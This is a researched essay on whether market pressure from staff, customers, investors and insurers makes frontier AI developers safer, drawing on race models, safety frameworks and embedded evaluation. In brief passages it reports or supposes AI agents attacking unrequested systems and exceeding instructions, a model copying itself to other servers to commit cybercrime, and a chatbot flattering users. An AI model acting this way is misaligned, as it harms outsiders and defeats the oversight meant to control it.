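# Do Talent, Customers, Investors and Insurers Make AI Developers Safer?

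## What it means for a market to reward a safer AI developer

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The main American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, made by its DeepMind division), Meta, and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI and its Grok models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI compete with them, often by publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

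AI developers decide how much to spend on safety practices. A safety practice is a costly step that lowers the risk from a model, such as testing before release, outside evaluation, security against theft, or delay. The law settles some of these decisions but leaves many to the company. One hope is that workers, customers, investors and insurers will push developers to be more careful by preferring to deal with those that are. A market rewards a safer developer when the extra talent, sales, investment or insurance savings it gains from its safety practices are worth at least what those practices cost.

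### What each group can withhold

Researchers can withhold their labour. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can change employers easily. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that non-compete clauses are void in California, where much of the workforce lives. Some researchers leave publicly. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

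Customers can withhold revenue. They include people with a monthly subscription, companies that build a model into their own software, and governments.

Investors can withhold capital, though some developers need it much more than others. When Trout surveyed the industry's finances in 2025, Google and Meta had large profits from their other businesses, while one estimate put OpenAI's loss for 2024 at $5 billion. The sums have changed since then, but a company that can pay for its next model with advertising revenue still depends less on investors.

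Insurers can withhold cover, which is the promise to pay when someone makes a claim against the developer. Less drastically, they can charge a risky developer more or make cover conditional on certain precautions. A developer that loses cover could also lose customers, because business customers practically require their AI suppliers to hold general liability and cyber policies.

### Four conditions for pressure to work

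Economists have a standard account of how buyers make ordinary products safer, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied it to AI. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will refuse the dangerous product or pay less for it. A company that hopes to sell to them again then has a reason to take care. The same reasoning extends to staff, investors and insurers, and for any of them it needs four things to be true:

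1. The group can observe the safety practice.
2. The group cares about it.
3. The group has somewhere else to go.
4. The group costs the developer more by leaving than the practice costs.

When each of these conditions holds for only some customers, the effects multiply. Suppose a developer makes $800 million a year in profit from one set of customers (the figures are invented). Half of them can tell whether it tests its models properly, half of those care, and half of the ones who care could switch to a rival. The developer risks losing only $100 million of that profit. These customers therefore give it a reason to spend $50 million on a testing programme, but not to accept a delay that costs $200 million.

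Buyers have trouble judging how safe an AI system is. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who can't inspect the aircraft's software, and add that even specialists find neural networks hard to explain. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method when a failure might be catastrophic or irreversible. The developer may misjudge the risk too. In the economic models that Trout reviews, the less buyers can see of a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the level that would be best for society.

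Customers who object to a developer's practices need a rival that is both good enough for the job and more careful. Good-enough rivals are common. One July 2026 newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. Close substitutes can help safety. Trout describes economic models in which companies with similar products compete for each other's customers by improving safety, sometimes taking more care than is efficient. But if every developer skips the same practice, a customer who objects can only stop using frontier models.

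Paying for testing is often the smaller part of what a developer gives up by adopting a safety practice. Askell and colleagues also count weaker performance, lost income from products the company declines to build, and the advantage it may lose by coming second. Race models are mostly about this last loss, since they treat lost time as the main drawback of taking care.

### Product harm and third-party harm

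Even a well-informed buyer will care more about some harms than others, and the main dividing line is who gets hurt.

Product harm falls on the buyer or user of an AI system. A small example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

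The ruling does not identify the technology behind the chatbot, but when an airline buys one from an outside developer, self-interest alone can push that developer to improve it. If the chatbot fails, the passenger loses money and complains. The airline pays damages, gets some bad press, and knows which product failed. When the contract comes up for renewal, the airline can demand a better chatbot or switch suppliers.

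Third-party harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, used Claude to break into a string of companies. At one airline, they got into systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. If that airline had never used Claude, it would have had no contract or subscription to cancel, and its passengers would have had even less influence over the developer. The attackers did not need their own account either, since one of them worked for about three weeks through an AI access key stolen from another company.

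Economists call a loss like the airline's an externality, which is a cost that a company's choice imposes on others and that the company does not pay. If a developer leaves out a safeguard that would have stopped the break-in, it saves the price of the safeguard and the airline bears the loss. The cost stops being external only if something, such as a lawsuit or a fine, makes the developer pay it.

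A law firm that uses the same model to summarise contracts loses nothing in the break-in. If it moves to a developer with stricter safeguards, it has to rebuild its software and retrain its staff, while the benefit goes to strangers. Losing one law firm will probably not change the original developer's policy either. Stricter safeguards could even make the product worse for the firm, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse some innocent ones. (Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both kinds of refusal for this reason.) The attackers, who are also users, would prefer no safeguards at all. Some buyers will object on principle, as some people pay extra for fair-trade coffee, but they have little self-interested reason to do so.

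Many failures harm both customers and outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over brake parts. Bad brakes endanger both drivers and pedestrians, so drivers who want good brakes for their own sake also protect pedestrians. Some AI safety practices may work the same way, such as security that keeps customers' data private and also keeps criminals out. Buyers have the least reason to pay for practices that protect only outsiders.

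Trout sorts accidents by victim and by scale, and counts those that cause more than $100 million in harm as catastrophic. A catastrophic accident can harm customers or outsiders. If an AI coding agent introduced a bug into a core technology platform and caused widespread shutdowns, customers would be among the victims, and they would be furious. Trout's example for outsiders is a model with no customers yet that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He concludes that market forces do much to prevent accidents that harm customers, while preventing accidents that harm outsiders depends far more on legal liability.

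There is some evidence that markets behave like this. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied 40 cases between 2001 and 2011 in which British authorities announced a penalty against a listed company. They measured how each company's share price moved over three days, adjusting for the movement of the whole market. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products, the shares fell by 2.62% on average. In the 14 cases where it had wronged third parties, for example through weak controls on money laundering, they rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Fines don't explain the gap, since the average fine was larger in the third-party cases. The economists argue that customers who learn that a company cheats its customers will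 trade with it on terms less favourable to it, but have no reason to change their dealings if it harmed strangers.

Fourteen cases is a small sample, most of the companies were in finance, and lax money-laundering checks are very different from a cyberattack on a power grid. But pollution, which is closer to physical danger, shows much the same pattern. In research on environmental violations summarised by the asset manager Mirova, expected legal penalties accounted for most of what shareholders lost, and the reputational loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For fraud, where the victims are people the company trades with, lost reputation made up over 90% of the loss. Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should fine companies much more heavily for harming third parties, because the market won't punish them.

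Researchers, investors and insurers differ somewhat from buyers in why they might care about harm to outsiders. Researchers may care from conviction, and Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that technology workers had already shown this. Investors lose money if a court makes the developer pay damages. An insurer that sells liability cover takes on injured outsiders' claims, up to the limit of the policy. The incentive from liability depends on the law holding the developer responsible, and it weakens when the developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award.

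### Safety and safety reputation

Outsiders respond to a developer's safety reputation, which is what they believe about how safe it is. That belief can be wrong, so a company can have a good reputation without being especially safe.

A developer can count as safer by doing well on whatever outsiders can measure. Artificial Analysis launched its index in December 2026 to help users and decision-makers choose models. It combines four public evaluations with a test of whether a model's refusals hold up against common tricks. The results are useful, but a developer could score well and still guard its models poorly against theft or rush its private tests, since nobody can check either by prompting the finished product. Broader gradings have a different problem, because one overall rank can hide a serious dispute. Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*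 that the experts who put Anthropic first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index also criticised the company's "questionable military engagements".

Reputations also go out of date. A company can publish a strict policy, earn praise for it, and loosen it later when fewer people are paying attention. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

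When the danger is a rare disaster, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one developer's practices leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a rival's leave 0.1%, the first developer is ten times as dangerous. But over five years, the first has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the rival has a 99.5% chance, so an outsider who looks only at their histories will usually see no difference.

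Disclosing misuse can count against a company. Anthropic published its account of the ShinyHunters break-ins after its staff went looking for misuse. David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, predicted that some of the press would report only that criminals had used Claude. A developer that never looked would have had nothing embarrassing to publish. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, quotes Agranovich's warning that if companies are neither rewarded for disclosure nor required to disclose, "they'll stop". Martin also points out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects, so readers can't tell from these cases whether Claude is misused more or less than its rivals.

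### Laggards

A laggard is a frontier developer that adopts fewer safety practices than its main rivals, or adopts them later. The term describes what a company does, so a laggard may still have a good reputation for safety or the most capable model on the market. The term is also relative, so a company can be ahead of the laggards without being safe. A ranking that put Anthropic first also found the whole industry falling short on "existential" threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

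Laggards matter so much because third-party harm can come from any one developer. If four companies block a certain kind of attack and a fifth does not, attackers can use the fifth company's model, provided it is capable enough. Improvements at the other four then protect outsiders less than one might expect.

The real test of market pressure is whether researchers, customers, investors and insurers can change the developers least inclined to change. A company whose leaders already want to be careful might have adopted a given practice without any pressure, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that customers or investors caused it. A laggard has shown less interest in safety, so a change in its behaviour would be stronger evidence, but it may also have attracted the staff, customers and investors who care least about safety.

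## The view that competition can spread safety practices

Developers that lag on safety might improve without being forced to, if lagging hurt them enough. Anthropic has long defended its own existence partly on these grounds. It hopes to start a race to the top, in which one developer's safety practices push rivals to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said the aim was to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

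Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained the idea as proving by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them to the rest of the industry. The name is a little misleading because it can suggest a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

### How one company's practice could spread

The argument begins with a leading developer showing that a safety practice is affordable. Anthropic's best example is a set of safeguards it switched on in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen what users type and what the model writes. Anthropic (2026) reported in its announcement of a new safety policy that it had put these safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost.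 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is highly critical of Amodei, describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Its safety practices did not ruin it, though it might have earned more without them. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Next, outsiders come to expect the practice. Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When recruits accept an offer, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that the other companies nearly always become more interested in X after hearing this from a few people, and that he has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

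This is a striking claim, but it comes from an interested party, and Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. Becoming interested in a practice is also some way short of adopting it. (Whether researchers really choose employers this way is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

Finally, rivals can lose recruits and sales if they lack a safety practice that outsiders now expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing programme would cost a rival $40 million a year. While no developer has such a programme, going without costs the rival only $5 million in lost recruits and sales, so it goes without. If a leader then adopts the programme and talks about it, that loss rises to $30 million, which is still less than the cost of the programme. But if the leader also publishes its methods, and this cuts the cost of the programme to $25 million, the rival saves money by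 copying, even if its executives care no more about safety than before. The same arithmetic suggests that a delay costing $2 billion would not spread.

A leading company interested only in profit would have some reason to keep its safety methods secret, since they stop attracting extra recruits once all its rivals use them. Anthropic says it wants rivals to copy it. Amodei also thinks rivals feel more pressure to follow a careful company when it is ahead of them, but he admits that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the field.

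Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave more general reasons to think that companies can compete and still be careful. A company that releases a dangerous product risks losing repeat business from wary buyers, being sued, and bringing burdensome regulation on its whole industry. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally reduce safety to a minimum. Askell and colleagues thought this was most likely because regulation, liability, industry standards and customers together make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. They thought AI companies had the same incentives, but weaker ones.

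They also treated care as a problem of cooperation, because many developers would prefer a safer industry but hesitate to move alone. Developers cooperate more easily when they trust each other, when all of them gain a lot if everyone takes care, and when all of them lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by taking care when others don't, and gains little by cheating. The last two conditions matter a good deal in the cases below.

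### Promises to cover copyright claims

By 2023 artists and authors were suing AI developers for training models on their work. Business customers worried that they too would face lawsuits, for publishing what a model had written or drawn. In June Adobe offered to protect business users of its Firefly image generator. In September Microsoft promised to defend paying business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the assistants' output, and to pay any damages or settlement, if the customers had used the built-in filters. Google made a similar promise in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December.

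Three leading developers had matched Microsoft within four months. Meta did the opposite with its open-weight Llama models, whose licence required users to protect Meta against claims arising from their use of the models.

No law required these promises. Market pressure explains them well, because the loss would otherwise fall on the customer, the customer's lawyer can read the promise in the contract, and several other suppliers offer comparable models. Anthropic made the promise after others had, so the pressure evidently works on companies that did not start the trend. The promise was also fairly cheap, since copyright owners were mostly suing the developers, who had to defend themselves anyway.

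It is a borderline example of a safety practice, though. Promising to pay for a lawsuit doesn't stop a model from reproducing someone's book, although it gives the developer a reason to prevent that. The promise also protects the people who buy the model, and one would expect competition to work best at protecting buyers.

### Published safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are a harder test, because they mostly concern harm to third parties. A framework is a document setting out how a developer will check its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and was the first company to publish such a framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for instance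 at helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards.

Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Meta took seventeen months, until February 2025, when xAI also published a draft. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published nothing comparable by the end of 2025.

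Pressure from governments could also explain the dates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies including Meta and xAI promised governments to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs just as the deadline arrived, and Google DeepMind had published its own a few days before the Seoul meeting. Only OpenAI's framework looks like a quick response to a competitor, and governments were asking developers about their safety policies when OpenAI wrote it.

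A defender of the race to the top can fairly reply that officials were able to ask for a framework because Anthropic had shown them one. Anthropic always hoped that its policy would become a voluntary standard or inform legislation. It now points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which have started to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But in that case Anthropic persuaded governments to get the laggards to follow, and customers, staff and investors may have had little to do with it.

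A company can also copy a framework without copying the care behind it. Frameworks vary in how much detail they contain and how faithfully companies follow them, and a company can publish one without changing its plans much. There is some evidence that companies copy substance too. According to Anthropic, some other companies have introduced classifiers against biological weapons that resemble its own. These classifiers protect third parties, and most paying customers would never notice if they were missing, so they are better evidence for the optimistic view than published frameworks are. Rivals have scrutinised Anthropic as well. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for example, publicly criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research.

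### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Testers who see only the model also can't judge the company's safety procedures, for example whether it monitors every place where the model runs. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do embedded evaluation, so it stands to benefit if developers accept the argument.

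Anthropic committed on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Later that day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

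OpenAI thus made the same promise within a day and began to put it into practice about a month after Anthropic did. It is less clear how closely OpenAI's practice matches Anthropic's. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* that six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance.

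OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, with access that depends on the task. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it another way. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, although that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad to see the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

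The new agreement with Apollo Research was still an improvement on what OpenAI had offered before. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Under the new agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

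Altman's pledge came so soon after Anthropic's that it is hard to explain except as a response to a rival, but OpenAI's programme has more possible causes. On 29 September the White House brought AI companies together to sign an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as a way of keeping that agreement and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The government was not pushing very hard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to companies to press ahead and police themselves. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments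 binding, which would give a company some reason to act early.

OpenAI's own problems might have led it to invite outsiders in even if Anthropic had done nothing. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sizov reports that after late August, more cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, at more than one company, and that these cases strengthened calls for independent checks.

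Anthropic probably made embedded evaluation cheaper for rivals to copy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Rivals can hire some of the same people, as OpenAI has done with METR.

The other large developers have promised less. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but its pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators does not require a company to give anyone the same access as an employee. Karpf reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but this does not commit SpaceX to anything.

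Even at the company that went first, competition limits what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers outside the company must still take much of the assessment on trust.

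### Commitments that weakened when rivals did not match them

If developers tie their safety practices to what rivals do, one company's carelessness can spread too. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

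Anthropic made a bigger change to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The company had said in 2023 that it would delay AI development that might be dangerous, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that, under the new version, Anthropic will no longer delay such development if it believes it does not lead its competitors. Earlier versions had already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

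Anthropic gave several reasons. It said its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, citing RAND Corporation research that found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

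The policy document also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer quotes this passage and also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments had not seemed sensible "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is awkward for a company that hopes to lead by example, because the company is conceding that its example would not be enough to get competitors to join a long pause.

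This change is still consistent with the idea that a developer's willingness to keep a safeguard depends on how much it would lose if rivals didn't copy it. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain alone and loosened the commitment that could have made it fall behind the other leading developers. In the terms used by Askell and colleagues, a developer that installs classifiers loses little if nobody copies it, while a developer that pauses alone could lose almost everything it has built. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of rivals from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry. It has also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

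Opinions differ on how much damage this did. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

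Amodei no longer relies on example alone. In his September essay he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to make those rivals do the same. He also argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that the industry coordinate this slowdown, and said that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

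## The view that competition rewards speed over safety

Amodei turned to governments because rivals can overtake a developer that slows down alone. Critics of the race to the top think competition usually makes developers less careful, mainly because other people would suffer most of the resulting harm.

Competition would be much less dangerous if an unsafe AI system could hurt only its developer and that developer's customers. The developer would be risking its own future, and customers who wanted a safer system would pay for one, as parents do when they buy a car seat. Customers do not always want much safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only 2% of its buyers took them, but those buyers were mostly taking the risk themselves. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers strangers, and a developer that saves money by leaving out safeguards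 against this can pass part of the saving on to its customers.

Competition can reduce care even without this externality. A company may accept more danger to itself to keep up with its rivals, and anything that improves its chance of winning reduces theirs. The companies then put more into winning than is good for them as a group. The pressure is greatest when they are close, since saving a little time could decide the race. A company far ahead or far behind gains little by hurrying.

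The New York legislator Alex Bores also argues, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, that when some of today's AI developers skip safety steps and reach the market first, the others face pressure to do the same. Economists have tried to work out when this happens.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

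A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the cost balance when

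s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if the two teams minded losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they would take every precaution.

These calculations cover only the teams in the race. The winner suffers the full effects of any disaster it causes, but still takes the risk because being more careful would make it more likely to lose.

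Extra competitors can make this race safer in one case. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. When capability matters much more than risk-taking, this effect outweighs the added competitive pressure. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. When capability matters less (µ = 1), the chance rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

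Real developers can see much of each other's progress, because they sell their AI systems and publish test results. When every team in the model knows every other team's capability, adding teams always increases the danger. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

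*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

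When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though building AGI has become a losing bet. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion, and otherwise earns its builder $100 billion. A firm that could decide for the whole industry would not build it, because it would expect to lose $20 billion. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $80 billion. Joining the race with an even chance of winning reduces that expected loss to $50 billion.

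A new competitor can still make this race safer if it is cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a public project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. A private firm that convincingly commits to caution can have the same effect, which gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. Giving each firm more resources can also help when there are few firms, but above the critical number it raises the risk of catastrophe.

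### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied a decision that developers make several times a year. Two companies have each built a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it for one period and release it only if the test finds no problem. The main quantities are:

- λ, the probability that a product is unsafe
- L, what an unsafe product would cost a company serving the whole market
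- k, the share of the market that a company keeps if it releases first and its rival arrives a period later

They assume that k is more than half. Early users supply data that improves the product, and customers who have built their work around one system find it expensive to switch.

Suppose a market is worth $10 billion in each period, λ = 20%, L = $45 billion, and tests catch every problem. An untested release then has an expected first-period loss of $1 billion (0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $45 billion). If the companies could decide together, they would both test.

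Now suppose that the two products always share the same flaws and that k is 70%. A company that releases first gains an extra 20% of a $10 billion market in the 80% of cases where the products are safe, which is worth $1.6 billion. That is more than the $1 billion loss, so each company releases without testing, whatever it expects the other to do. Each can expect to earn $3.5 billion over the two periods, compared with $4 billion if both had waited. If k were 60%, each would skip the test only if it expected its rival to skip it, and if k were 55%, both would test.

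Competition can also make companies wait. If tests are unreliable and the products are similar, a company can learn more by letting its rival release first and watching what happens. Choi and colleagues find that when the danger is moderate, fewer companies may release early than would maximise their combined profits. They call this a market failure, although people at risk from the product might welcome it. When the danger is lower, the companies race to release, and when it is high enough, neither wants to release early anyway.

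The paper also assumes that companies can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it after one period. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a model that has copied itself to other people's servers.

### The prize and the shared risk

These models don't show how much of the hurry comes from the prize and how much from the externality. Gan (2026) tried to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. They do this during a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

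Racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. These figures come from a scenario based largely on one by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of the real danger.

Gan then removed the two causes one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first closed more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. Removing it after the externality closed less, and the contest's average share over the two orders was 65%. In a version where development at full speed carried a 25% risk, the average was 44%. The prize therefore seems to matter at least as much as the externality in the main case, but this partly reflects Gan's assumptions. He set the strength of the contest so that racing developers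 would spend half their computing power on research. He also counted only the harm that developers do to each other, and the externality would have been larger if he had included harm to the public.

Gan also finds limits to what copying can achieve. When one developer alone slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Even if every developer had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk in the main scenario would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because they would still be racing. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. *The Suicide Region* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a similarly bleak conclusion, that the race stops only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves.

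### What a delay has to earn back

Suppose a manager is deciding whether to postpone a model's release because outside evaluators want an extra month with it. The developer's yearly revenue is $40 billion, and the delay would cost it $1 billion in sales. (The figures are invented, and all sales are equally profitable.) If the developer skips the evaluation, some customers will leave. The evaluation pays for itself only if those customers would have spent at least $1 billion, or 2.5% of the year's revenue.

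That may sound like a low bar, but many customers may never learn that the developer skipped an evaluation.

The evaluation has to protect more revenue to justify the delay if a rival keeps the customers it gains. Suppose that customers worth $1 billion a year sign with a rival during the delay and stay for four years. The delay then costs $4 billion, and the evaluation has to protect 10% of a year's revenue. If the customers who object to a skipped evaluation would also stay away for four years, that share falls back to 2.5%.

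However, the switching costs that Choi and colleagues describe give a developer reason to skip the evaluation in both cases. A new customer who picks the faster rival is likely to stay there. An existing customer who dislikes the skipped evaluation is likely to put up with it, because leaving is expensive.

The delay would cost much less if every developer had to wait the same month. Customers would have no newer model to switch to, so most of the sales would come later. If the developer lost only $200 million, the threshold would be 0.5%. A developer can therefore oppose adopting a practice alone and still sincerely support a law that requires it of everyone.

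Developers seem to find this kind of delay hard to accept. Trout points to a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and takes them as evidence that the companies neglect catastrophic risks.

### One careless developer is enough

Competition does push companies to fix some safety problems quickly. In his post *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and the company hurries to fix it. In April 2025, for example, users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them excessively, and Altman announced on a Sunday that fixes were coming, some that day. Once one company solves such a problem, its rivals face pressure to solve it too.

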